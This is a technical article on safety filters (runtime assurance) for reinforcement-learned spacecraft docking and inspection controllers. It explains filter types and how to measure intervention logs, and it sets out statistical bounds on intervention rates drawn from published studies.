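# What Safety-Filter Interventions Reveal About a Learned Spacecraft Controller

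## How a safety filter works with a learned spacecraft controller

A safety filter, also called runtime assurance (RTA), is software that sits between a spacecraft's controller and its thrusters or reaction wheels. It checks each command before the spacecraft carries it out, passing safe commands through unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. It works with any controller, but it matters most for those learned by trial and error, because nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network what it will do in every situation. The filter lets engineers base their proof of safety on a smaller component that they can analyse. It also logs an intervention at each time step when the command sent differs from the controller's own. Whether a small number of interventions indicates a good controller depends first on how the controller, filter and spacecraft interact.

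The learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network. At each time step it takes in an observation, such as the craft's position and velocity, and outputs a thrust or torque command. A simulator then computes the craft's next state, and a reward function written by the designers scores the result. An episode is one run from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total reward per episode, often over millions of time steps, and then the designers freeze the network. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical trained policy as small (two to six hidden layers) and deterministic, meaning that the same observation always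 produces the same command. The designers can convey what they want from the policy only through the reward or the situations it encounters in training.

In each cycle, sensors estimate the spacecraft's state, the policy computes a command from that estimate, the filter tests the command and sends either it or a substitute, and the spacecraft's motion produces the next state. The filter needs no access to the inside of the policy. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) counts this as a main advantage, because engineers can design the filter without reference to the controller. The policy and filter can also run at different rates. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), the policy issues a command every 10 seconds and the filter acts every second.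 Between policy commands, the filter tests its own last output, so a correction can stay in force for several seconds without looking like a new one.

### Docking and inspection

Most of the spacecraft evidence comes from two simulated tasks. In both, a controlled spacecraft, called the deputy, approaches or inspects a passive one, called the chief.

The docking task appears in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). The deputy, a 12 kg spacecraft, starts at rest 100 to 150 m from the chief. It docks if it comes within 20 m of the chief at less than 0.2 m/s, and crashes if it is moving faster than that inside the 20 m. It also fails if it strays beyond 200 m or runs out of time.

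In the inspection task, the deputy has to move around the chief until its sensor has seen nearly all of the chief's surface. The 2024 version represents the chief as 100 points on a sphere with a 10 m radius, and a point counts as inspected only when it is in view and in sunlight. The secondary aim is to save fuel.

Both tasks use the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, the standard approximation for two craft close together when one of them follows a circular orbit. The equations describe the deputy's motion as seen from the chief. A deputy farther from the Earth than the chief accelerates outward, in proportion to its height above the chief. Forward motion along the orbit also pushes it outward, and outward motion pushes it backward. Out of the orbital plane, it swings like a mass on a spring. Thrust adds an acceleration equal to the thrust divided by the craft's mass. The orbital terms are small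 at these distances. At 100 m above the chief, the outward acceleration is about 0.0003 m/s², while a 1 N thruster gives a 12 kg craft about 0.083 m/s². The deputy can therefore easily overcome the orbital effects, but it brakes slowly, needing 12 seconds and 6 m to stop from 1 m/s.

The main safety constraint is a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches the chief. In docking, the limit is 0.2 m/s plus 2*n* times the distance to the chief, where *n* is the chief's orbital rate, 0.001027 radians per second. This allows 0.51 m/s at 150 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Velocity along each axis is also capped separately. The inspection papers add a minimum separation, an outer boundary and other rules, and the numbers vary between papers.

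| Constraint | Docking (2022) | Inspection (2023) | Inspection with attitude control (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit at distance *d* | 0.2 + 2*n*·*d* m/s | 0.2 + 2*n*·*d* m/s | 0.2 + 7.5*n*·*d* m/s |
| The same limit at 100 m | 0.41 m/s | 0.41 m/s | 0.97 m/s |
| Velocity cap per axis | 10 m/s | 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Minimum distance between centres | none; the speed limit guards against hard contact | 10 m | 15 m |
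| Outer boundary | 200 m, which ends the episode but is no part of the filter | 1,000 m | 800 m |
| Further rules | none | keep the sensor off the Sun; stay clear of the chief for 500 s if thrust fails; fuel limit | the Sun and thrust-failure rules, plus limits on temperature, battery charge and turning rate |

Within the 200 m docking arena, the speed limit never exceeds 0.61 m/s, so the 10 m/s cap has no effect on a deputy that obeys the speed limit. In practice, almost all docking interventions concern the deputy's speed on approach.

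### The allowed set and the safe set

The states that satisfy all of these constraints at a given moment make up the allowed set. A filter that intervened only at the edge of this set would often act too late. Suppose we ignore the speed limit and require only that the centres stay at least 10 m apart, and the deputy is 11 m away and closing at 0.6 m/s. This state is in the allowed set, but at a braking rate of about 0.08 m/s² the deputy needs more than 2 m to stop and has only 1 m, so no command can prevent a collision.

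The filter therefore works with a smaller set, the safe set. From any state in it, some sequence of commands within the craft's thrust limits keeps the craft inside the set from then on. Control theorists call such a set control invariant. For the collision rule, Dunlap and colleagues in 2023 replace "do not touch" with "still able to brake". With $d$ for the distance between centres, $r$ for the two collision radii added together and $a$ for the braking acceleration available in the worst case, the closing speed may not exceed

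$$\sqrt{2a\,(d - r)}.$$

At 11 m that comes to about 0.4 m/s, which rules out the deputy in the example.

The speed limit needs no such tightening, provided that the thrusters can always slow the craft as fast as the limit falls. The 2023 paper gives a formula for this condition, and with its values the craft needs at most about 0.008 m/s² of the 0.083 m/s² available. Substituting the docking task's 10 m/s cap raises the requirement to about 0.082 m/s², just below the available acceleration.

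All of this holds for the equations and thrust limits that the designers assumed. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this whole family of filters certifies safety against an assumed model and does not let the mission designer set a tolerated probability of violation.

### Four types of filter

Filters differ in what they do about an unsafe command and in how they recognise one. A simplex filter switches. It predicts the state that the policy's command would produce, and if that state lies outside the safe set it hands control to a backup controller:

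$$
u_{\text{sent}} =
\begin{cases}
u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if the predicted state lies in the safe set}\\
u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The backup is usually a simple control law that is worse at the task but keeps the spacecraft safe. Its command may be unrelated to the policy's.

An active set-invariance filter, or ASIF, looks instead for the smallest sufficient change. At every step it solves a small optimisation problem:

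$$
u_{\text{sent}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u_{\text{policy}} - u\|^2
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\dot h_i(x,u) + \alpha\big(h_i(x)\big) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every constraint } i.
$$

Here $u$ ranges over the commands that the thrusters can deliver, and $h_i(x)$ is the margin by which the state $x$ satisfies constraint $i$. The margin is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, and $\dot h_i$ is the rate at which it would change under $u$. The designer picks the function $\alpha$, which is zero at zero and grows with the margin, so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large but not at all at the edge.

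For the same policy in the same state, one filter can record an intervention while another records none. Suppose a deputy is travelling 0.1 m/s below its speed limit, the policy commands full thrust forward, and $\alpha(h) = 0.05h$ (a value chosen only for illustration). The ASIF then lets the margin shrink by at most 0.005 m/s each second. Full thrust would use up 0.083 m/s in one second, so the ASIF cuts the command to a small fraction and records an intervention. A simplex filter that looks one second ahead finds the craft still under the limit, so it lets full thrust through and records no intervention.

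Engineers choose separately how the filter detects danger. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe set that engineers have derived in advance, such as the braking rule above. An implicit filter instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted state onwards and checks whether the craft would stay within the allowed set. Hamilton and colleagues use an implicit filter in a side experiment in which a policy balances a pendulum. Their filter computes the state one step ahead, then simulates up to 100 further steps under the backup controller, and switches to the backup if any of these states is unsafe. With an implicit filter, engineers don't have to derive a safe set, which is hard to do without being too cautious, but the filter needs more computation at every step. Its safe set also depends on the particular backup controller, so a weak backup makes the safe set small.

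Combining the two ways of responding with the two ways of testing gives explicit simplex, implicit simplex, explicit ASIF and implicit ASIF. Hobbs and colleagues still use both distinctions in 2026, calling the responses switching and filtering intervention and the tests explicit and implicit monitoring.

### Safe system, good policy

An engineer may read the filter's log to learn whether the filtered system is safe or whether the policy itself is good, and the two answers can differ.

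Safety depends on the whole control loop, so a system can violate constraints even with its filter on. In the 2024 inspection paper, the policy trained and tested with the filter still broke some constraint on about 0.2 per cent of time steps. The many constraints occasionally conflicted, and Dunlap and colleagues had designed the filter to relax the less important ones when that happened. In the docking study, Hamilton and colleagues treat filtered runs as safe and report no violation counts for them, but their results suggest that some runs did break a constraint. One group of policies, trained without filter or penalty and tested behind an explicit simplex filter in two dimensions, has an average return (total reward per episode) of about −25. In the published reward function, only the deduction for speeding, at least 0.1 per step, is large enough to produce such a figure. These craft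 most likely exceeded the speed limit on well over a hundred steps per episode with the filter on, presumably by small amounts.

A safety filter can keep a spacecraft within its safety rule even when the learned policy is faulty. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained a policy to turn a spacecraft to a new attitude while keeping its telescope out of a forbidden cone, such as the region around the Sun. They used no filter in training, only a penalty in the reward for entering or nearing the cone. They then ran the finished policy 10,000 times without a filter and 10,000 times with an ASIF-style one. The telescope entered the cone in 2.66 per cent of the unfiltered runs and in none of the filtered ones. But in 0.22 per cent of the filtered runs, the spacecraft never settled on its target, and instead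 came to rest slightly off it or circled around a wrong direction. Yang and Ben-Larbi checked these runs one by one and traced the failures to the policy, which they judged to need more training.

In the docking task, a deputy can similarly obey the filter's speed limit throughout its approach and still fail. At 20 m the limit allows 0.24 m/s, but the task counts any speed above 0.2 m/s inside that radius as a crash.

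One kind of bad policy relevant to the second question is a *poorly aligned* one, whose learned aims differ from what its designers want, including the safety rules. "Aims" here means the outcomes that the policy's commands tend to bring about and that training has reinforced; it doesn't imply a mind. The docking reward shows how the difference can arise. It gives 0.0125 for each metre gained towards the chief and 1 for docking, and subtracts 1 for a crash or other failure. In the plainest form of training, the reward doesn't include the speed limit. A policy that learns to rush most of the way and brake late has learned what the reward reinforced, but it is poorly aligned because its designers wanted a slow approach throughout. Another policy may tend towards the right outcome but reach it clumsily, as may be the case in the unsettled pointing runs. An intervention looks the same in the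 log for both kinds of policy.

### The 2022 ablation study

An ablation study removes or swaps the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Hamilton and colleagues ran one on safety filters used during training, partly because they were dissatisfied with earlier work. When they re-ran published comparisons between "safe" and ordinary reinforcement learning under equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. In some of the original comparisons, the safe method had easier starting positions or better-tuned settings, and many relied on a single training run.

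Their own design has 88 configurations with ten training runs each, every run from a different random seed, which makes 880 trained policies. Eighty of the configurations are docking tasks and the other eight are the pendulum, so 800 of the policies control a spacecraft. The docking configurations cover every combination of two or three dimensions, the four filter types, two training algorithms and five training arrangements. One algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), learns from the commands of the current policy. The other, SAC (soft actor-critic), reuses stored experience and favours commands it has not yet tried. The arrangements are:

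- no filter and no safety penalty;
- no filter, with a penalty for breaking a constraint;
- a filter, with no penalty;
- a filter, with a penalty for each intervention;
- a filter whose corrected command replaces the policy's own in the training data.

Each docking policy trained for about a million time steps. The experimenters then tested the final version in 100 episodes with the filter on and 100 with it off, whether or not it had trained with the filter. Comparing the two sets of episodes can reveal *dependence*, which means that a policy is safe or successful only while a filter is active.

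Some features of the study's design limit what readers can conclude from its tables. Each row averages 1,000 episodes from ten policies, and the reported spread combines differences between policies with differences between episodes. A success rate of 50 per cent could therefore come from five reliable policies and five useless ones. The returns include safety penalties even for policies trained without them, so a low return does not necessarily mean that a policy did badly on the reward it was trained on. The reward values were also a poor fit for SAC, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge, because the task's designers had chosen them with PPO in mind. In two-dimensional docking, no group of SAC policies succeeded in more than 6 per cent of final episodes. The PPO half of the data is therefore the useful half for judging policies that anyone might fly.

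The study is also four years old, and its networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Later spacecraft studies have mostly used harder tasks but made fewer of the original comparisons. In 2024, Dunlap and colleagues kept the ten seeds and 100 test cases and moved to a spacecraft that controls its attitude as well as its position, but they tested each policy only under the condition in which it had trained and reported no intervention counts. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) applied learned inspection with a filter to flying drones. The short survey in *Illumination-Aware Active Perception for Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) lists further extensions, including filters for several spacecraft working close together. Yang and Ben-Larbi tested with the filter on and off, but only for one policy, which had trained without a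 filter. Hobbs and colleagues came closest to operational use by testing a learned pointing controller in orbit on a small satellite. The controller kept the satellite's sensor clear of the Sun, but they left the analysis of the filter's performance to a later publication.

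## Measuring how often and how strongly the filter intervenes

At every time step, a filter's log records the command the policy output and the command the spacecraft received. To judge a policy from this log, an engineer has to decide which differences between the two commands count as interventions, choose what to divide the count by, and then work out how well a limited number of test runs supports the result.

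### Which differences count

Let $u_t$ be the policy's command at step $t$, $\tilde u_t$ the command sent, and $c_t = \tilde u_t - u_t$ the correction. Counting every step with a non-zero correction would often count too many. An ASIF solves its optimisation problem numerically, so its answer can differ from the policy's command in the last decimal places even when that command was safe. Researchers therefore choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and count only larger changes:

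$$
I_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert c_t \rVert > \varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, define the intervention rate as the share of steps on which the correction exceeds $\varepsilon$. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar threshold to train a learned filter, rewarding it whenever its correction stays below the threshold.

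*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) sets the tolerance as a percentage of the command the filter sends. This works for a drone, whose rotors never stop, but less well for a spacecraft, which may coast for long periods. If the policy outputs 0.002 N and the filter sends 0.001 N, the correction is 100 per cent of that command but only a thousandth of what a 1 N thruster can deliver. A tolerance based on the thrust limit, as a fraction of it, avoids this problem.

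Units also matter when a policy controls both position and attitude. In the 2024 inspection task of Dunlap and colleagues, thrust is limited to 1 N per axis and torque to 0.001 N·m. If an engineer put both into one vector and counted only changes larger than 0.01, even a complete reversal of the torque would not count as an intervention. Dividing each component by its limit first puts them on the same scale.

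The engineer should also limit the policy's command to what the thrusters can deliver before comparing it with the command sent. Hamilton and colleagues' tables include a "Correction" column but do not define it. In two-dimensional docking, with each axis limited to ±1, two deliverable commands can differ by at most 2.83, yet one group of policies has an average correction of 12.8. Values this large occur only among the PPO policies, whose networks, unlike those of the SAC policies, can output numbers beyond the thrust limits. The column therefore most likely compares the filter's command with the network's raw output. Part of each "correction" would then be thrust that the craft could never have produced.

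### Measures of frequency and size

The table below defines the main measures for a test of $N$ episodes, where episode $e$ lasts $T_e$ steps of $\Delta t$ seconds each. The craft has mass $m$ and a thrust limit of $F_{\max}$ in each direction along each axis. The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values along the axes, and the subscript ∞ means the largest absolute value.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
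|---|---|---|
| Share of steps (the intervention rate) | $\sum_e \sum_t I_t \,/\, \sum_e T_e$ | Size, and whether interventions come singly or in runs |
| Share of episodes with any intervention | $\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{e : \sum_t I_t \ge 1\}$ | The difference between one intervention and 300 in the same episode |
| Bouts per episode | $\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{t : I_t = 1,\ I_{t-1} = 0\}$ | The length and size of each bout |
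| Time to first intervention | $\Delta t \cdot \min\{t : I_t = 1\}$ | Everything after the first intervention |
| Mean correction size | $\sum_t I_t \lVert c_t \rVert \,/\, \sum_t I_t$ | Frequency, and any rare large correction among many small ones |
| Maximum correction size | $\max_t \lVert c_t \rVert$ | Frequency and duration |
| Share of thrust authority | $\lVert c_t \rVert_\infty \,/\, 2F_{\max}$ | How long the correction lasted |
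| Total velocity change altered | $\sum_t \lVert c_t \rVert_1 \,\Delta t / m$ | Direction, so that opposite corrections add up instead of cancelling |
| Net velocity change added | $\sum_t (\lVert \tilde u_t \rVert_1 - \lVert u_t \rVert_1)\,\Delta t / m$ | Reversals of thrust, which use the same fuel as the original command |

Bout counts need care because they rise when a filter *chatters*, switching on and off in quick succession near the edge of the safe set. An engineer can merge bouts that are only a second or two apart, provided the report states the gap used. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* tracks chattering separately, by how much the command sent changes from step to step.

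Time to first intervention is undefined in an episode without interventions. Dropping those episodes makes the average too short, because they are the ones in which the policy went longest without one. A better measure is the share of all episodes that reach a given time, say 100 seconds, without an intervention. The maximum correction size can only grow as testing goes on, so a policy tested for 1,000 episodes will tend to look worse than an identical one tested for 100.

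The velocity measures use the fuel formula of Dunlap and colleagues, which adds up the thrust along the three axes, divides by the mass and multiplies by the time. In their final tests, the policies trained and tested with the filter used about 15.9 m/s per episode, against 10.9 m/s for those trained and tested without it. The two groups had learned to fly differently, so the 5 m/s difference doesn't measure how much the filter added. To isolate the filter's effect, the engineer has to compare the policy's command with the filtered command at each step of the same run. Even that comparison omits later consequences, since a burn that the filter prevents may reduce the braking needed a minute later.

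*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a study of drones, uses the size of a correction to measure how unsafe the command was. It subtracts the squared size of each correction from the training reward, which worked better in its experiments than the alternatives. Size is most useful as a measure of danger when the filter makes the smallest change needed for safety. A simplex filter replaces the whole command, so its correction can be large even when the policy's command was only just unsafe.

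None of these measures shows whether the correction worked. Many filters relax a constraint, by an amount called *slack*, when their optimisation problem has no solution. Kushwaha and Biron therefore report the share of steps with non-zero slack as well as the intervention rate. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, their filtered policy still broke the limit on 83 per cent of steps. A count of interventions alone would not distinguish this filter from one that kept the robot within the limit.

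### Two logs with the same rate

Suppose two policies each fly a 12 kg deputy along one axis for 20 seconds, issuing one command per second to a thruster that can push with up to 1 N in either direction. The filter changes four of the 20 commands in each run, but it only trims those four in the first run, while it reverses them in the second.

The trimmed policy commands 0.40 N towards the chief on steps 4, 9, 13 and 18, and each time the filter reduces this to 0.35 N. The filter leaves the reversed policy's commands unchanged until step 15. The policy then commands full thrust towards the chief for four seconds, and the filter replaces this with full thrust away from it.

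| Measure | Trimmed policy | Reversed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps | 20% | 20% |
| Bouts | 4 | 1 |
| First intervention | step 4 | step 15 |
| Mean and maximum correction size | 0.05 N | 2 N |
| Share of thrust authority | 2.5% | 100% |
| Total velocity change altered | 0.017 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Net velocity change added | −0.017 m/s | 0 |

The intervention rate does not distinguish the two policies, and the number of bouts and the time to first intervention both favour the reversed policy. But over those four seconds, the reversed policy would have sped the deputy up by 0.33 m/s when the filter required it to slow down by the same amount. Close to the chief, where the speed limit is about 0.24 m/s, that could cause a collision. The net velocity change does not show the reversal, because full thrust counts the same in both directions.

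The frequency and size of corrections can also change in opposite directions. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* tested a filter that accounts for future corrections as well as the current one, on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Compared with the standard version, it cut the overall magnitude of corrections by up to 25 per cent and the largest correction by up to 52 per cent. Looking further ahead also increased the number of corrections, because the filter intervened earlier. The controllers were the same with both filters, but an engineer who logged only the count would have concluded that they had become worse.

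### Choosing the denominator

Hamilton and colleagues report both interventions per episode and average episode length, so interventions per step can also be calculated. In two-dimensional docking with an explicit simplex filter, the PPO policies trained without a filter or penalty averaged 269 interventions in 451 steps with the filter on, or 60 per cent of steps. With the filter off, they averaged 132 violations in 261 steps, or 51 per cent. There were about twice as many interventions as violations per episode but only about 18 per cent more per step, mostly because episodes were longer with the filter on. The two counts also cover different events, since an intervention is a changed command and a violation is a state outside the limit.

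Counting interventions per step instead of per episode can reverse a ranking. PPO policies trained with the same filter, but without a penalty, averaged 242 interventions per episode, fewer than the 269 for policies trained without a filter. But their episodes lasted only 349 steps, so the filter intervened on 69 per cent of their steps, compared with 60 per cent for the policies trained without a filter.

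Measuring interventions as a share of steps also makes a policy look better if it wastes time. Among the SAC policies trained with a penalty for violations, the filter intervened on only 1.1 per cent of steps, but these policies docked in only 0.3 per cent of episodes. In almost all the others, they flew around until the limit of 1,000 steps. They look much worse when interventions are divided by successful dockings, with about 3,600 interventions per docking against about 450 for the PPO policies with the 60 per cent rate. The SAC figure is rough because it rests on only three dockings in 1,000 episodes, but no plausible error would make these policies good. Idle time can also be removed by counting only the steps on which the constraint could matter, such as those within 50 m of the chief.

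The intervention rate can be averaged over steps or over episodes, and the results can differ widely. Suppose one episode has 10 interventions in 1,000 steps and another has 50 in 100 steps. Pooling the steps gives every step equal weight and yields 60 in 1,100, or 5.5 per cent. Averaging the two episodes' rates gives each episode equal weight and yields 25.5 per cent. The percentages above are pooled because only the pooled rate can be calculated from tables like those of Hamilton and colleagues.

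The choice also matters when the policy and filter run at different speeds, as in the inspection task of Dunlap and colleagues. Suppose the filter corrects a 10-second command in the first second and leaves the corrected version alone for the other nine. The filter intervenes in one of 10 steps if its output is compared with its input, which after the first second is its own previous output, but in all 10 if its output is compared with the policy's command. If every command needed such a correction, the published intervention rate could therefore be either 10 or 100 per cent.

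### Why the episode is the unit

A test of 1,000 episodes with 700 steps each produces 700,000 steps, but they are far from independent. A deputy that is flying too fast will almost certainly still be too fast a second later, so one mistake can affect many consecutive steps. An engineer who treated the steps as independent trials would calculate a margin of error that is far too small.

Interventions cluster strongly in the docking data. In the two-dimensional explicit simplex tests, the PPO policies trained with a penalty for violations averaged 1.04 interventions per episode, with a standard deviation of 2.44. If interventions had occurred independently at a constant rate, their number per episode would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation would be about 1.02. The actual variance is nearly six times as large. Some episodes or some policies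 therefore had many interventions, and most others probably had none.

The episode is a better unit because each one starts from a new position, but episodes are not always independent tests. Dunlap and colleagues ran each of their ten policies on the same 100 starting conditions, for a total of 1,000 episodes. Any dangerous starting condition missing from those 100 is missing from all 1,000 episodes, so for questions about starting conditions, the sample size is closer to 100.

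The starting conditions also limit where the result applies. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* kept only starts from which the unfiltered controller broke a constraint at least five times and the filter could still keep the system safe. This suits a comparison of filters, but the resulting rates can't be used to estimate rates for ordinary starts. Any statistical bound holds only for the conditions from which the test episodes were drawn, which may differ from those in operation.

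### Bounds for rare interventions

When interventions are rare, the usual interval of the average plus or minus two standard errors is unreliable. With no interventions, it gives zero plus or minus zero, which would imply that the policy could never need correcting. A more useful measure is an upper bound, the highest true rate that would still produce a count this low with reasonable probability, by convention 5 per cent.

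Suppose a policy flies $n$ independent episodes without an intervention. If the true probability of an intervention in an episode is $p$, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$
p \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 episodes without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3 per cent. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without an intervention. The same rule applies to violations. Yang and Ben-Larbi's telescope never entered its forbidden cone in 10,000 filtered runs, so the upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.03 per cent.

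For one group in their docking study, Hamilton and colleagues trained ten PPO policies for three-dimensional docking with an implicit simplex filter and a penalty for each intervention. In the final tests with the filter on, the policies averaged 0.0010 interventions per episode, with a standard deviation of 0.0316. A single intervention in 1,000 episodes would produce both figures.

The figures also imply that the undefined "Correction" column covers only the steps on which the filter intervened. The column gives 0.0008 ± 0.0247 for this group, which matches a single non-zero value of about 0.78 among 1,000 episodes. One correction averaged over every step of an episode would have given a value far below 0.78. The filter's one correction was therefore substantial, at about three quarters of one thruster's limit.

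If the number of interventions in 1,000 episodes follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, the chance of seeing one or none is $e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$. This falls to 5 per cent at $\mu = 4.74$, so the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.0047 interventions per episode, or one in roughly 210 episodes. The matching group with an explicit simplex filter had no interventions in 1,000 episodes, so its upper bound is about 0.003 per episode. The difference between one intervention and none is too small to rank the two groups.

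The bound of 0.0047 applies to the ten policies taken together. At least nine of them had no interventions in their own 100 episodes, so the bound for each of those is about 0.03. An engineer who chose one of these policies to fly could therefore rule out intervention rates above about one in 33 episodes. Ruling out rates above one in 210 would require some other reason to think that all ten policies behave alike.

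These bounds account only for chance, not for violations that the filter does not detect. With the filter off, the same ten policies averaged 1.16 violations per episode, although policies that almost never need correcting should fly much the same with or without it.

Some averages can also hide rare interventions. For most of their results, Dunlap and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the data and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme episodes from skewing the average. But if a policy needed the filter in a fifth of its episodes, the interquartile mean of its interventions would be zero. Dunlap and colleagues therefore use the ordinary mean for constraint violations.

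### Differences between training seeds

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies. A margin of error for a training method has to include these differences. With $S$ policies from different seeds and $E$ test episodes for each, the standard error of the overall average is approximately

$$
\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seeds}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episodes}}^2}{S E}},
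$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seeds}}$ is the standard deviation of the policies' true averages and $\sigma_{\text{episodes}}$ the standard deviation between episodes of the same policy. More episodes shrink only the second term. If the policies differ greatly, the only remedy is to train more of them.

Published tables often leave out the information needed for this calculation. For example, the ten PPO policies had 1.04 ± 2.44 interventions per episode. If all ten behave alike and the spread comes entirely from differences between episodes, the standard error is about 0.08. If the spread comes entirely from differences between policies, the standard error is about 0.77. The published spread combines the two, so the standard error could lie anywhere between these values. For yes-or-no results such as docking success, the reported spread adds no information, because the average alone determines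 it. A table listing a separate rate for each of the ten policies would supply the missing information with little effort.

An experiment with few seeds may also miss bad policies by chance. Suppose that a share $b$ of all training runs would lead to a bad policy, however the engineer defines "bad". The chance that $S$ runs include none is $(1-b)^S$, and setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper bound on $b$. The rule of three is too crude for such small samples. Ten good policies out of ten are compatible with up to 26 per cent of future runs producing bad ones. For the five seeds of *Safety Filtering While Training*, the figure would be 45 per cent, and for the three seeds of Kushwaha and Biron it would be 63 per cent.

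Kushwaha and Biron report that their filter intervened on about 0.02 per cent of steps in a task where a cart follows a moving target while balancing a pole. They conclude that the policy has "internalized the constraint". The rate comes from ten final episodes for each of the three seeds. If the episodes lasted a few hundred steps, the filter intervened only once or twice in total. If one of the 30 episodes was affected, the true share of affected episodes could be as high as 15 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is much weaker than the low percentage makes it appear.

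Variation between seeds matters less to an engineer who has already chosen one frozen policy. That engineer needs many episodes flown by that policy, and the records of the other nine add little. But if the engineer chose the policy for its clean record, that record can understate its intervention rate. Suppose all ten policies have the same true rate of one intervention per 100 episodes. Each then has a 37 per cent chance of no interventions in 100 episodes, so three or four of the ten will probably have clean records. An engineer who picks one of these has selected it partly for luck, and should test it again on new episodes before quoting a rate.

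### Learning more from quiet logs

Plain simulation needs more episodes as interventions become rarer. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of an estimate from $N$ simulations as $(1-p)/(pN)$, where $p$ is the probability of the event. To estimate a probability of one in 1,000 with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value, an engineer needs about 100,000 episodes. For a probability of one in 100,000, the engineer needs about 10 million.

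A yes-or-no count of interventions doesn't record how close a policy came to triggering one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual filter as binary: it computes a continuous safety margin and intervenes when the margin falls to a threshold. Suppose two policies each complete 100 episodes without an intervention, but one always stays at least 0.1 m/s below the speed limit while the other often comes within 0.001 m/s of it. Both have a count of zero, but the logged margins would show the difference.

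Which margin to log depends on the filter. The distance between the craft's state and the edge of the safe set is easy to record, but while the filter is active it partly measures the filter's own work. The margin of the policy's command is more informative. For an ASIF, this is

$$
q_t = \min_i \Big[\dot h_i(x_t, u_t) + \alpha\big(h_i(x_t)\big)\Big],
$$

which is the filter's own test applied to the command that the policy asked for. If the thrusters can deliver the command, the ASIF lets it through whenever $q_t$ is zero or more. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the deputy is 0.1 m/s below its speed limit and the ASIF lets that gap close at no more than 0.005 m/s². A command that closes it at 0.004 m/s² passes with 0.001 m/s² to spare. For a simplex filter, the corresponding quantity is the margin of the state that the filter predicts. The lowest value in each episode then indicates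 how close the policy came to an intervention.

A record of the lowest margin is useful only if it includes the units and limits. Kushwaha and Biron log the lowest margin in each episode and report a value of about 1.81 for the cart that follows a target. But they also state that the cart must stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so no margin in metres could exceed 0.4, and the reader cannot tell how close the cart came to its limit.

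#### Splitting a rare event into steps

Margins also make it possible to estimate the probability of interventions too rare to show up in an ordinary test. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* breaks a rare event down into a series of less rare ones, each conditional on the one before. For a safety filter, the engineer would first simulate 1,000 episodes and find the margin below which only a tenth of them fall. The simulator saves the state of each of these episodes at the moment it crosses that level. The next 1,000 runs start from the saved states, and the engineer finds the lower margin that a tenth of them reach. If a tenth of a third set of runs then go on to an intervention, the estimated probability per episode is

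$$
0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001.
$$

In the ideal case, 3,000 runs in total would give a standard error of about 16 per cent of the estimate, compared with 58 per cent for 3,000 ordinary episodes. The real gain is smaller, because runs that start from the same saved state resemble one another. The method also needs some randomness after the start, because if both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, every restart from a saved state repeats the same flight. In that case, the engineer has to add realistic sensor noise or thruster error, or search over starting conditions instead.

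#### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling takes that second route. The engineer deliberately simulates the conditions in which interventions are likely, then gives each result a weight that corrects for having chosen them too often. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability density of condition $x$ and $q(x)$ the density used in the test, the estimate is

$$
\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{intervention in run } n]\;\frac{p(x_n)}{q(x_n)}.
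$$

Suppose a deputy normally starts at any distance between 100 and 150 m with equal probability, and the engineer suspects that the closest starts cause trouble. Starts between 100 and 105 m make up a tenth of normal episodes, but the engineer uses them in half of a 1,000-run test. Each close run has a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each of the others has a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the filter intervenes in 10 of the close runs and none of the others, the estimated share of normal episodes with an intervention is 10 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. An ordinary test of the same size would have produced about two such episodes, too few for a useful estimate.

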